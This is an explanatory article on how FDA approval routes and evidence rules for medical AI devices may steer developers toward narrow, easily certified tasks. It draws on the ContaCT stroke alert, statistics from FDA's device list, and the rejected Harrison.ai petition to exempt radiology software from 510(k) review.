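# Do evaluation and approval regimes steer AI development toward easily certified narrow tasks?

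## How AI products are approved, and what it would mean for approval to steer them

An approval regime is a set of rules under which a product must pass a review or test before anyone may sell or deploy it. Governments apply such regimes to medicines, aircraft and, in many countries, the artificial intelligence (AI) software that doctors use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical AI as a medical device. It authorized the first such product in 1995, and no other branch of AI has so long a public record of approvals. Companies, doctors and researchers disagree about whether this review draws developers to tasks whose success is easy to demonstrate and away from harder tasks that would do more good.

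### A stroke alert, from stated use to authorization

In some strokes, a clot blocks one of the brain's large arteries, and specialists have little time to treat it. Viz.ai built a program called ContaCT to bring them in sooner. When a patient has a CT angiogram, a scan that uses contrast dye to show the blood vessels, the hospital's system sends a copy to ContaCT. The program traces the large vessels and measures how far the dye extends along them. If that length is below a fixed threshold of 60 millimeters, the program sends a message to a specialist's phone. Meanwhile, a radiologist reads the same scan in the usual way.

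Viz.ai limited ContaCT's stated use to "notification-only", meaning doctors may not rely on it to make or confirm a diagnosis, and this limit shaped what the company had to prove. According to Innolitics' *ContaCT*, a page that reproduces FDA's decision summary, Viz.ai ran no study of doctors working with the software, because its only diagnostic output is the notification. The company tested the program on 300 stored scans from two US sites, about half of which showed a blockage. It excluded scans with metal artifacts, missing slices or badly timed dye. Neuroradiologists judged each scan, with an additional reader where they disagreed, and the majority view was used as the correct answer.

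ContaCT flagged 87.8% of the scans with a blockage, missing roughly one in eight, and sent no alert for 89.6% of the scans without one. FDA accepted the misses because a radiologist would still read every scan. Viz.ai also compared waiting times in the 44 cases in which ContaCT had correctly raised an alert and the hospital's report recorded when the radiologist called the specialist. On average, the radiologist called 58.7 minutes after the scan, while the software's alert took 7.3 minutes. FDA acknowledged that using this subset might bias the comparison, but judged the difference large enough to outweigh the bias.

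Time to notification was a surrogate measure, a quickly observed result used in place of the outcome people care about. Nobody measured whether patients recovered better. The case for a health benefit came from published research, including an estimate that each minute saved before treatment adds an average of 4.2 days of healthy life. Viz.ai applied on September 29, 2017, and the FDA authorized the product on February 13, 2018.

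### The three FDA routes

FDA sorts devices by risk into classes I (lowest), II and III (highest). A new type of device automatically starts in class III by law, however small its risk, as FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) explains. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) describes it as requiring robust clinical evidence and an in-depth review, and few AI products have taken this route.

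Most AI medical devices take the route known as 510(k) clearance. The applicant names a predicate, a device already lawfully on the US market, and argues that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018) sets out the steps. The two devices must share an intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the applicant must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Applications typically do not include clinical data. Once cleared, a device can itself serve as a predicate, so chains of equivalence build up over time.

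*Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a paper by FDA staff, distinguishes a device's intended use, which is its general purpose, from its indications, which specify the disease and the patients. A new device can differ from its predicate in its indications and still share the intended use, so an alert for one abnormality can serve as the predicate for an alert for another.

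ContaCT had no predicate, so Viz.ai used the De Novo route, which is for novel devices of low or moderate risk. A De Novo grant puts the device in class I or II and creates a category that later devices can use. ContaCT is in class II, so FDA attached special controls that every device in its category must meet. These require applicants to supply test results for the software on its own and to show that it provides effective triage, for example by shortening the time to review. The category excludes software that marks a spot on the image or removes cases from the radiologist's queue.

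When FDA authorized ContaCT, it said that later triage software with the same imaging use could go through 510(k). FDA assigned this type of device the product code QAS, and Alshahrani (2026) counts 85 further clearances under that code in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. One rival product, described in Innolitics' *StrokeSENS LVO*, looks for the same blocked arteries. Its maker tested it on 400 stored scans and reported 89.4% sensitivity (the share of blockages it caught) and 87.4% specificity (the share of clear scans it correctly did not flag). HALO, whose 510(k) summary Innolitics also reproduces, alerts for the same finding.

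It costs less to follow an existing device than to introduce a new kind. From October 2026, the standard application fee is $28,653 for a 510(k), $191,020 for a De Novo request and $636,732 for premarket approval, according to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. Qualifying small businesses pay a quarter of those fees. A De Novo applicant must also work out with FDA what evidence a new kind of device requires, which adds to the cost. Reliance on 510(k) is not unique to AI. Across all medical devices, FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)* reports 4,151 510(k) submissions and 69 De Novo requests in fiscal 2025.

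### Detection, diagnosis and triage

Imaging software can do several jobs with the same scan, and FDA treats software for different jobs as different types of device. Detection software directs the person reading the scan to a suspicious spot. Diagnostic software characterizes such a spot, for instance by scoring how likely it is to be cancer. Triage software such as ContaCT alerts someone that a case may be urgent, without pointing to anything in the image. FDA (2025) also lists software that both detects and diagnoses.

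The evidence a product needs depends on what it does. A standalone study tests the software's output alone against a reference answer. In a reader study, several clinicians read the same cases with and without the software. Petrick and colleagues write that FDA generally wants a reader study when a clinician has to interact with a device or interpret its output. A standalone study saves time and money because nobody has to recruit readers, as *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* points out, but it cannot show how the software performs in clinical practice. Reader studies are also limited, because many use old scans and an unnaturally high share of diseased cases, and withhold the patient history that a doctor would normally have.

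If Viz.ai's program had drawn a circle around the clot, it would have fallen outside the triage category and would probably have needed a reader study, even though the underlying algorithm could have been much the same.

### Concentration, crowding and steering

Discussions of this record often treat three separate claims as one. One is that products are concentrated in a few fields, which is true, since radiology accounts for about three quarters of the AI devices on the FDA's list.

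Crowding means that many developers work on the same task while other tasks of comparable value have few developers or none. A field with many products isn't crowded if each product looks for something different. Product codes measure crowding only roughly, because QAS covers alerts for many findings (a finding is one abnormality that imaging software may detect or flag) and because new versions of old products add to the count. Alshahrani traced 35 list entries from the company Aidoc to six product names, mostly triage software cleared again for further findings. Innolitics records that ContaCT, renamed Viz LVO, also received a later clearance. The 85 clearances therefore represent far fewer than 85 rival stroke alerts. Product codes also don't measure the value of tasks that nobody took up, and without that information an observer cannot tell crowding from a sensible response to a serious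 disease.

Steering is the causal claim that developers would have chosen different tasks under a different approval or testing rule. Neither concentration nor crowding establishes it. Alshahrani mentions several common explanations for radiology's lead, including the abundance of standardized digital images, the suitability of image reading for deep learning (the technique behind most recent imaging AI), and early FDA classifications that gave later applicants a template. Counts of authorizations cannot distinguish between these explanations. Crowding can also arise without a regulator through herding, where each developer's choice depends on what the others do or seem likely to do.

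Showing that approval steers development requires comparing what developers build under different rules. One such comparison became possible in January 2020, when FDA moved certain detection software, including programs that look for breast cancer on mammograms and nodules on lung X-rays, from class III to the less strictly regulated class II. A researcher could compare the tasks developers took up before and after the change. Because deep learning was improving everywhere in those years, the researcher would also need a second group of devices whose rules stayed the same. Some developers may have acted early, since FDA had proposed the change in June 2018. And because both classes are regulated, the comparison could not show what developers would build with no approval at all.

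Developers can also respond to a rule by changing what they claim about a product without changing the product much. Sandalow and colleagues report that some developers design tools to stay outside FDA's jurisdiction, for example by avoiding explicit medical claims. This is an effect of regulation, but it counts as steering only if the task changes too. Steering might benefit patients if it turned developers away from products whose benefit nobody could demonstrate.

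### Performing a task and verifying it

The worry about steering rests on the difference between doing a task and checking that someone has done it well. In mathematics, finding a proof may take years, but once it is written in a formal language, a computer program can check every step quickly. The check guarantees that the conclusion follows, but not that the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant. Advising on a patient with several interacting illnesses is hard, and so is checking the advice. Specialists may disagree about the right course, the outcome arrives late, and nobody sees what would have happened under different advice.

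A task is easily certified if convincing evidence of success is cheap and quick to produce. A narrow task has a fixed input, a fixed kind of output and one stated use. The two properties often go together, but neither implies the other, and neither makes a task easy to do.

| | Narrow task | Broad task |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to do, easy to certify | Outlining the liver on a CT scan | Finding a quoted sentence in any document a user supplies |
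| Hard to do, easy to certify | Splitting one very large number into its prime factors | Writing machine-checked proofs in any branch of mathematics |
| Easy to do, hard to certify | Sending pill reminders in order to prevent strokes | Everyday conversation meant to improve a person's mood over years |
| Hard to do, hard to certify | Predicting from a mammogram who will later develop breast cancer | Advising on a patient with several interacting illnesses |

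The pill reminder is in its row only because of the words "in order to prevent strokes". If the maker claimed only that the message arrives on time, an afternoon of testing would be enough. Hill (2024) writes in *AI in imaging* that the performance data a regulator requires generally depend on what the manufacturer claims. Viz.ai claimed earlier notification, and stored scans were enough to support that claim. A claim that patients walk better three months later would have required a different and much longer study.

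Mammography shows that a narrow task can be hard to certify. In April 2026 FDA refused a petition to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review, and part of the argument was about whether users would notice a device's errors. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports FDA's reply that a doctor often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one on a screening mammogram without a biopsy. Predictions take longer to check. AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* describes Allix5, which was authorized through De Novo in May 2025 and estimates a woman's future risk of breast cancer. The developer has to wait long after the scan to learn who develops cancer, unless it can find old mammograms from women whose later health is on record.

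Hill ranks five kinds of imaging AI from least to most potential to improve health care: outlining a known structure, detecting an abnormality, enhancing an image, identifying the signature of a disease, and predicting an outcome. A panel of radiologists can supply the reference answer for the first two, because the software automates work that radiologists already do. Checking a prediction requires knowing what later happened to the patient. If the ranking is right, the more valuable kinds of imaging AI tend to be harder to certify, and a rule that rewards easily gathered evidence would pull developers toward the less valuable ones. But the ranking is one author's judgment, and the stroke alert fits it badly because it is a detection product that may have a large benefit.

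### Frontier models, and three views of the medical record

A frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the current best in capability, has no single stated use to test, so a regime built on stated uses fits it poorly. As of June 2026, FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI, which produces text or images, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Outside medicine, developers and independent testers evaluate frontier models for skill and danger, but a good result is not normally a licence to sell. The results inform customers and help developers decide whether to release a model. If such tests steer development, they do so mainly through reputation, sales and company policy.

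There are three main views of how approval has affected medical AI. The first is that approval rules push developers toward narrow, easily certified tasks. Harrison.ai, the company behind the rejected petition, argues in *Closing the AI innovation gap* that regulation, not technology, is slowing the spread of radiology AI in the United States. The second is that developers would crowd onto the same tasks even without a regulator, because each watches its rivals and wants the same data and customers. The third is that narrow approvals are justified despite their drawbacks. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected to the petition because it would have let entirely new products into clinics without premarket review.

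## What the US list of authorized medical AI shows

FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorized. On October 15, 2026, Alshahrani copied all 1,614 entries then on the list, with decision dates from September 1995 to June 2026. Each entry records one authorization in six fields: the date, the submission number, the device's name, the company, the product code and the lead panel (the FDA specialty group that handled the review). Alshahrani identified each approval route from the submission number's prefix and merged the names of companies in the same corporate group.

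Only 42 entries date from before 2016. FDA authorized 18 AI devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. The radiology panel led the review of 1,230 entries (76.2%), the cardiovascular panel 154 and the neurology panel 73. FDA cleared 1,553 devices (96.2%) through 510(k), granted 40 De Novo requests and gave 21 premarket approvals.

Radiology devices rarely came through De Novo or premarket approval, the two less common routes. Of the 1,230 radiology entries, 18 did, against 43 of the 384 entries from all other specialties. After adjusting for period, Alshahrani estimated that the odds of having taken one of these routes were about one-seventh as high for radiology entries as for others (odds ratio 0.14). Alshahrani suggests that the reason is access to predicates, the earlier devices that an applicant can cite. FDA authorized the first radiology entry, a program for finding suspicious spots on mammograms,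 in 1998, and later applicants had a growing pool to cite. This fits the view that approval rules draw developers into radiology. It would also happen if developers had gone into radiology for other reasons, because every product cleared there becomes a possible predicate for the next.

The list uses 181 product codes, and five of them account for 793 entries, or 49.1%. None of the five corresponds to a narrow task such as spotting a collapsed lung. Two cover general image-processing software (466 entries between them), and the other three cover ultrasound, CT and magnetic resonance (MR) scanners. The code for triage alerts, QAS, comes sixth with 86 entries.

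### One stroke alert and the products that followed it

QAS is still the clearest case of companies following a first entrant. FDA created the category for ContaCT, Viz.ai's stroke alert, and the 85 later clearances went to 27 manufacturer groups, about three each. Some of these companies built rival stroke alerts, while others, such as Aidoc, used the category to move on to new findings.

Moving to a new finding could still be a form of steering, even though it is not crowding in the strict sense. The product is still a notification that its maker can test on stored scans, which gives a developer who might have attempted a diagnosis a cheaper option. The list does not show how many developers were in that position.

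Other De Novo grants led to fewer later clearances. Of the 40 grants, 22 created codes that later devices used, for a total of 181 clearances, nearly half of them under QAS. The next largest groups were software for diagnosing breast disease on MR images (21 later clearances), detecting polyps during a colonoscopy (19) and detecting wrist fractures (9). The remaining codes had seven or fewer each. Given time, a grant usually leads to later clearances, since 16 of the 19 grants made before 2023 already had at least one.

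A developer who follows an existing device can also expect a shorter review. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, examined the 952 entries on the list in November 2024 and found a median review time of 134 days for 510(k) applications and 264 days for De Novo requests. Radiology devices took a median of 127 days and pathology devices 260. These gaps would give developers a reason to build familiar kinds of device, although part of the difference must come from the devices themselves, since a new kind of product raises more questions.

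*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers the authorizations of 2024. Most of those devices relied on recently authorized predicates, however, and several rarely cited the same one, so they were not all following a handful of old products.

### Entries, products and scanners

Because of repeat clearances like Aidoc's, the list has more entries than products. When Alshahrani grouped the 1,614 entries by manufacturer and product name, they became 1,195 devices, and radiology's share fell from 76.2% to 73.5%. But this grouping introduces another error, because it combines Aidoc's alerts for different findings into a few products, although each alert does a separate job. Counting how many companies look for the same finding requires reading the stated uses in FDA's decision summaries, which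 Alshahrani did not do.

Scanners skew the list more. Nearly a quarter of the entries (399) are under codes for imaging equipment, mainly ultrasound, CT and MR machines. The AI in these machines typically reduces noise, reconstructs the image, positions the patient or takes measurements. Seven large manufacturers, including GE HealthCare, Siemens Healthineers and Philips, hold 288 of these entries. A company that already sells CT scanners and adds noise reduction to its next model has not, in any relevant sense, chosen an easily certified task over a harder one. Without these entries, radiology's share of the list would be about 68%, assuming the radiology panel reviewed all 399.

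### Whether radiology's share is falling

Radiology's share of new entries peaked in 2020-2022 and has fallen since. The pattern survives both corrections.

| Radiology's share of | 2016-2019 | 2020-2022 | 2023-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 62.1% | 85.7% | 76.8% |
| Distinct products | 61.1% | 83.4% | 74.3% |
| Entries other than scanners (approximate) | 56% | 80% | 69% |

The number of product codes appearing for the first time also rose, from 23 in 2020-2022 to 80 in 2023-2026, and the number of panels with at least one entry rose from 10 to 16. There would probably be fewer new categories if approval rules were confining developers to existing ones.

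These figures make the change look somewhat larger than it was. The FDA authorized more than twice as many devices in the later period, so new codes rose only from about six to about eight per hundred entries. The panel count of 16 looks more like a recovery than an expansion, because the count was already 15 in 2016-2019, on fewer than half as many entries as in 2020-2022. Radiology also kept growing in absolute terms, from 347 entries to 750.

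Some of the growth outside radiology repeats the pattern within it. Gastroenterology and urology went from four entries to 22, of which 16 were polyp detectors. Anesthesiology went from three to 22, half of them home tests for sleep apnea. Neurology's entries rose from six to 53 and were more varied. They included 21 systems for surgical navigation or robotic guidance and 14 for analyzing brain waves or sleep.

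Two other teams analyzed the list as it stood at the end of 2025, with 1,430 entries, and described the trend in radiology's share differently. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, reported that the share fell from 85.5% in 2020-2022 to 77.5% in 2023-2025, and called this the first significant decline on record. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, looked at each year separately and saw "no sustained downward trend", with radiology making up at least 76% of new entries in every year from 2020 to 2025.

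The disagreement is mostly about the starting point. Radiology's share has fallen since its peak, but in 2023-2026 it is close to the 75.4% that Alshahrani calculates for all the years before 2023 combined. Golshani and Joseph's word "stable" leaves out a real rise and fall, and Lee and Youn's "diversification" could suggest a longer trend than three years of data can support.

Lee and Youn also offer a concentration index as confirmation of the decline. The index is the sum of the squared shares of all specialties, so it would be 1 if every device belonged to one specialty. It fell from 0.738 to 0.612. But radiology's squared share contributes 0.731 to the first figure and 0.601 to the second, so the index is nearly the same measurement as radiology's share.

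Lee and Youn found that large established manufacturers had 93.0% of their entries in radiology, against 71.8% for start-ups, and that the gap did not change significantly over time. All these companies face the same FDA rules, so a company's existing products and customers seem to affect its choice of specialty, though start-ups without a scanner business still went mostly into radiology. These company categories are rough, because Lee and Youn sorted many of the smaller companies by founding year and naming conventions instead of checking each one. Lee and Youn count 576 manufacturers, while Golshani and Joseph report 740 because they treated every spelling of a company's name as a separate firm.

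### Psychiatry, pathology and children

Golshani and Joseph found no entries under a psychiatry or behavioral health panel. They warn that this does not necessarily mean no such products exist, since FDA may have reviewed them under other panels. Neurology may be one of those panels, because Zapotoczny and colleagues mention autism among the conditions that might explain why neurology accounts for so many of the devices intended for children.

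Pathology, the specialty that examines tissue and cells, had nine entries at the end of 2025 and ten by June 2026. Four of the ten came through 510(k), three needed a De Novo grant and three needed premarket approval. In radiology, only 1.5% of entries took either of the last two routes. Pathology developers have therefore had few predicates to follow. Ten entries are too few to show whether this kept other developers away, and Lee and Youn point to a different obstacle, the late conversion of glass slides into digital images.

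Devices for children are scarce too. Zapotoczny and colleagues found that 42 of the 952 entries (4.4%) had labels specifically covering patients aged 0 to 17, and 35 of those also covered adults. The other seven entries are for five products made only for children, the first of which reached the market in 2020. Ten of the 18 clinical areas, including gastroenterology, ophthalmology and dentistry, had no device with a specific pediatric label.

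The 4.4% figure is based on labels and probably understates how many devices doctors use on children. US rules do not require manufacturers to state an age range on device labels. Of the 948 devices whose stated use was available, 565 did not mention age, and another 102 had a general label such as "all ages". None of those 102 listed a registered clinical trial that would let a doctor check whether the maker had tested the device on children.

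Devices labeled for an age range under 18 had a median review time of 162 days, against 134 for other devices. They also listed a registered trial more often (14.3% against 2.2%). Zapotoczny and colleagues think reviewers may expect more evidence specific to children. If so, naming children on the label means extra work for a small market, which a manufacturer can avoid by not mentioning age. The shortage of children's scans for training and testing could also discourage manufacturers from naming children, and the two effects are hard to separate.

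### The claim that three diseases account for 60% of models

Deena Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress) that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of radiology models but only a minority of US imaging. She adds that spine, thyroid, vascular, and head and neck imaging have few products. This is one of the most specific statements of the crowding claim, but she gives no source for the 60%, so readers can check it only against other counts.

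The 60 percent figure cannot be right for the FDA list as a whole. Sixty percent of the 1,230 radiology entries is about 740. Excluding scanners leaves only about 830 radiology entries, so every other disease and use would have to fit into the remaining 90 or so. Lee and Youn counted 75 entries for dental imaging and radiation therapy planning alone. The figure might hold for a smaller group, such as software that detects or triages a named disease.

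Surveys of the wider market support the general pattern better than they support Mousa's figure of 60%. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, listed 100 products on sale in Europe, of which 38 were for the brain and nervous system, 31 for the chest and 12 for the breast. Mousa's figure would hold there only if about three quarters of those 81 products were for her three diseases, and both brain and chest imaging cover many others. *How do providers of artificial intelligence (AI) solutions propose and legitimize*, a survey from 2021, included products without any approval. Applications for the brain, chest, lung and breast made up 53% of its total, which is below 60% even if all of them were for stroke or the two cancers.

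An earlier survey by the same method, *Applications of artificial intelligence (AI) in diagnostic radiology*, comes closest to Mousa's account of the gaps. It found that brain applications were the most common, followed by those for the lungs, heart and breast, while few dealt with the spine or thyroid. Most applications (95%) worked on a single region of the body.

Developers favored much the same organs even though the European products had to satisfy a different regulator from FDA and half of the applications in the 2021 survey had no approval anywhere. This counts against any explanation based on FDA's categories alone. Approval regimes in general may still influence what developers build, since companies often plan to sell in several countries and may choose a product with future approval in mind.

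Radiology's lead over the next field is clearly much smaller in Japan than in the United States. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found 40 AI products among the medical software that Japan's regulator had approved. Twenty were for radiology and 15 for endoscopy or laparoscopy, in which a doctor views the inside of the body through a camera. Japan's count leaves out scanners, so the shares are not directly comparable with the American ones.

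### What is missing from the list

FDA adds a device to the list only after authorizing it. The list therefore omits a pathology tool that a start-up dropped after learning what evidence FDA would want, as well as any application that FDA refused or a company withdrew. It also doesn't show whether an application became narrower during review. If a company set out to diagnose a disease but settled for sending a notification, its entry looks the same as that of a company that planned only the notification. Steering would produce exactly these cases, so a researcher looking for it would need to compare the final authorizations with companies' early plans or records of their discussions with FDA.

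The list doesn't include every authorized AI device. FDA finds most devices by searching public documents for AI-related terms, and it adds some long after the decision, once it has published a summary. That is probably why Lee and Youn counted 331 authorizations for 2025 and Alshahrani, using a later copy of the list, counted 335. A change in how FDA searches could also make a specialty appear to grow.

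The list doesn't record whether any hospital uses a product or whether it helps patients. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists use any AI in their practice. A crowded product code may therefore contain many devices with few users, in which case the crowding matters less to patients than to investors.

The largest gap in the list is the lack of information about products that nobody built. To judge whether one more pathology tool would have helped patients as much as one more triage alert, a researcher would need to know how many patients each could help, how much it would change their treatment, and whether the training data existed. The FDA collects none of this information for the list.

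## The view that approval rules push developers toward narrow tasks

FDA's list cannot show products that were never built, but some companies sell the same software in a broader form outside the United States. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* (Hillis, Visser and colleagues, 2024) compared the European and US versions of three programs that read chest X-rays. The program from Annalise.ai, now part of Harrison.ai, looked for 124 findings in Europe, but FDA had cleared the same algorithm for five. Qure.ai's looked for 15 findings in Europe and was cleared for one in the US, and Lunit's looked for 10 and was cleared for two. The US versions from Annalise.ai and Lunit could report only whether a finding was present, whereas the European versions could also mark its location on the image.

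Harrison.ai blames FDA's rules for this difference. It argues that FDA wants separate evidence for each finding, so each added finding makes an application more expensive. A predicate reduces the cost and gives the applicant some idea of what FDA will accept. By this argument, a company that wants to sell in the United States does best to apply for a few findings that others have already taken through review.

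### Evidence for each finding

FDA largely accepts the premise of this view. Carey reports that when FDA turned down Harrison.ai's request for an exemption in April 2026, it explained that work on one finding may not carry over to another. Another finding may require different clinical expertise, different scans and a different way of establishing the correct answer.

For some types of device, the FDA also sets a numerical minimum. Hillis and colleagues cite QFM, the product code for software that moves scans with suspected lesions up the reading queue. Such software must have an area under the curve above 0.95, which means that more than 95% of the time it must give a higher score to a random scan with the lesion than to a random scan without it. European rules set no minimum and tie expected performance to the manufacturer's claims.

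Companies can include several findings in one US application, but Harrison.ai has averaged only about 1.4 per clearance. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, the company reports nine clearances covering 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CT scans.

Evidence accounts for most of the cost of each application. At the standard fee of $28,653, a company that applied for 124 findings one at a time would pay FDA about $3.6 million, before the cost of testing. Dreyer's slides for FDA's advisers, *Narrow vs Generative AI*, put the cost of standalone testing in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. A reader study costs more. Testing costs need not rise in proportion to the number of findings, however, because one scan can contain several findings and the same experts can label them all.

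The part of the argument about predicates also has some support. Hillis and colleagues note that an earlier device gives later applicants performance figures to aim for, and they suggest that the cheaper route may lead manufacturers to cut features that go beyond the predicate. The alternative, a De Novo request, can take more than a year from receipt to decision, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*.

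Eye screening looks at first like a clear case of companies following an already authorized device. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025) found three programs authorized in the US to analyze images of the eye. All three detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. IDx-DR was authorized first, through the De Novo pathway, and the makers of EyeArt and AEYE-DS then obtained 510(k) clearance by citing it as their predicate. None is authorized for glaucoma or age-related macular degeneration, although several programs sold in Europe look for both.

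But EyeArt's maker ran its main trial before FDA had authorized IDx-DR, so it chose diabetic retinopathy before there was a predicate to follow. The predicate made EyeArt's route to market cheaper, but it can't explain the choice of disease. Diabetic retinopathy is also the most common target among the programs sold elsewhere. Ong and colleagues link this to medical need, since the disease is a leading cause of preventable blindness in working-age people, and to national screening programs that can use the software.

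### An illustration with 5 and 124 findings

A worked example gives a sense of how the burden grows. The numbers are an illustration, not FDA requirements.

Suppose a developer expects its software to catch 90% of the cases of each finding, and wants to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of cases is 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d², where p is the expected sensitivity (0.9) and d is the margin of error (0.05). For each finding, the developer needs about 139 scans that contain it. The developer also needs scans without the finding to measure false alarms, but it can use the same ones for many findings.

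Suppose also that each finding has a 95% chance of passing its test, that the results are independent, and that FDA clears the product only if every finding passes.

| Findings in the application | Positive cases needed | Chance that all pass | Findings expected to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139 | 95% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 695 | 77% | 4.75 |
| 20 | 2,780 | 36% | 19 |
| 124 | 17,236 | 0.2% | about 118 |

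To have the same 77% chance with 124 findings as with five, the developer would need a 99.8% chance on each one.

The 0.2% chance applies only if every finding must pass and the findings pass or fail independently. If the developer can drop the findings that fail, it can expect to lose about six and sell a product with the other 118. When findings tend to fail together, perhaps because one hospital supplied poor scans, the chance that all of them pass is higher than 0.2%.

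Dropping findings doesn't save the cost of testing them, because the developer learns which ones fail only after paying for the study. It also creates a problem for the regulator, because some weak findings will pass by luck, and more will pass as the developer tries more findings. The FDA would have good reason to ask for a stricter threshold or a second test.

Some scans show more than one finding, which brings the number needed below 17,236, but rare findings push it back up. If a finding appears on one scan in a thousand, the developer has to search about 139,000 ordinary scans to collect 139 examples. A rule that requires separate evidence for each finding still allows a broad product, but it gives the developer a reason to leave out any finding that would cost more to test than it would add in sales. Rare findings are the most likely to be left out.

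### The petition

Harrison.ai tried to remove the need for repeated applications. In October 2025, the consulting firm Rubrum Advising petitioned FDA on its behalf. US law allows FDA to exempt a type of class II device from 510(k) review if it decides the review isn't necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. FDA's notice *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), which opened docket FDA-2025-P-5560 for comment, describes the request.

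The exemption would have covered four types of radiology software: triage alerts, image analyzers that detect abnormalities, software that diagnoses lesions suspected of being cancer, and software that both detects and diagnoses. To qualify, a manufacturer would have needed at least one earlier clearance. A triage clearance would have let it release only further triage products without review, while a clearance for detection or diagnosis would have covered all of the other three types.

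The manufacturer would also have had to monitor its products after sale, publish information about them and train users. The special controls for each type would have stayed in force, so companies would still have had to test new products, but FDA would not have checked the results before the products reached hospitals.

The petition's case rested on differences between countries. Carey, in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, summarizes its claim that manufacturers often cut down their product for the US market and seek clearance for a few narrowly defined diagnostic tasks. The law would have treated the petition as granted if FDA had not replied within 180 days. FDA replied on April 1, 2026, less than three weeks before the deadline, after receiving more than 45 comments, most of them opposed.

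### FDA's reasons for refusing

FDA disagreed with the petition's assumption that a company with one clearance had shown it could develop such software safely. It said that when it clears a device, it does not judge how the company will develop the next one, and that a company may hold a clearance without any experience with the processes used to develop the cleared device. FDA also objected to treating detection and diagnosis as interchangeable, because a test of whether software finds a lesion can't show whether it scores a lesion correctly.

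FDA was also dissatisfied with the plans for monitoring devices after sale. The petition gave it no way to evaluate each company's plan, so manufacturers would have decided for themselves what the risks required. Aguilar (2026) reports in *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* that the petition also cited the small number of adverse events linked to these devices. FDA answered that companies don't report false positives and similar errors as adverse events, and that its own review may partly explain the low numbers. Either point makes the low numbers poor evidence that review is unnecessary.

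FDA concluded that the exemption would be against the public interest and that the law did not allow it, according to *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026). The refusal was not certain in advance, because the administration had told FDA to remove barriers for health AI companies, and the agency's new head of digital health had been chief medical officer of Annalise.ai, as Radiology Business' *FDA picks radiologist to fill key AI-related role* reports.

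Much of FDA's reply supports the claim that its rules make broad products expensive. FDA argued that the extra evidence required for each additional finding was necessary. The two sides disagree mainly about whether that evidence benefits patients enough to justify its cost.

### Change plans and the company's reply

FDA suggested that manufacturers could achieve some of what the petition sought with a predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes future changes to its software and how it will test them. Once FDA has authorized the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

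Harrison.ai replied that these plans do not solve the main problem, because FDA's evidence requirements remain unsuited to software that looks for many findings. With a plan, a developer can avoid a new application and the wait for a decision, but it still has to test each change as agreed with FDA. Hillis and colleagues had earlier warned that a company may not know which changes it will need when it first applies. They expected some companies to write vague plans to leave room for later changes, and others to go without a plan if FDA asked for too much.

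The company proposed changing the evidence FDA requires instead. It endorsed a suggestion from the public comments that FDA rely mainly on standalone studies, since clinicians check the software's output anyway. It also wanted FDA to give more weight to data from hospitals abroad and to count time saved by radiologists as a clinical benefit. The first two changes would make broad products cheaper to certify. But the claim that clinicians check the output is weakest when they can't see the answer in the image, as FDA argued about mammograms.

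The two sides also drew opposite lessons from one statistic in FDA's letter, and accounts of it differ. Carey reports that every 510(k) FDA had *cleared* under one product code over several years had been put on hold during review, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Harrison.ai says the statistic covers all applications *filed* under the code, and attributes the holds to performance testing "in most cases".

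If Carey's version is right, the count covers only companies that eventually satisfied FDA, so it doesn't show how many applicants failed or gave up. The count includes those applicants if Harrison.ai's version is right, and nobody got through without a hold. Neither account gives the number of applications or the rate of holds for other kinds of device, so the figure can't show that FDA is unusually strict with imaging AI.

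Many of the companies in the count already had an authorization for similar software. FDA took this as evidence that experience with one product doesn't guarantee good testing of the next, while Harrison.ai took it as a sign that FDA's expectations are at fault. The holds fit either explanation, but they weaken the idea that a predicate makes review predictable, because any of these devices cleared through 510(k) had a predicate and, on both accounts, FDA still put it on hold.

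### Comparisons with other countries

Keith Dreyer and James Hillis, two physicians at Massachusetts General Hospital, criticized FDA more broadly in RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026). They repeated the comparison of 124 chest X-ray findings abroad with five in the United States. They added that 97% of ophthalmology AI devices were available in the European Union and 8% in the United States, and that FDA had authorized only one of 26 pathology devices on sale in Europe and Britain.

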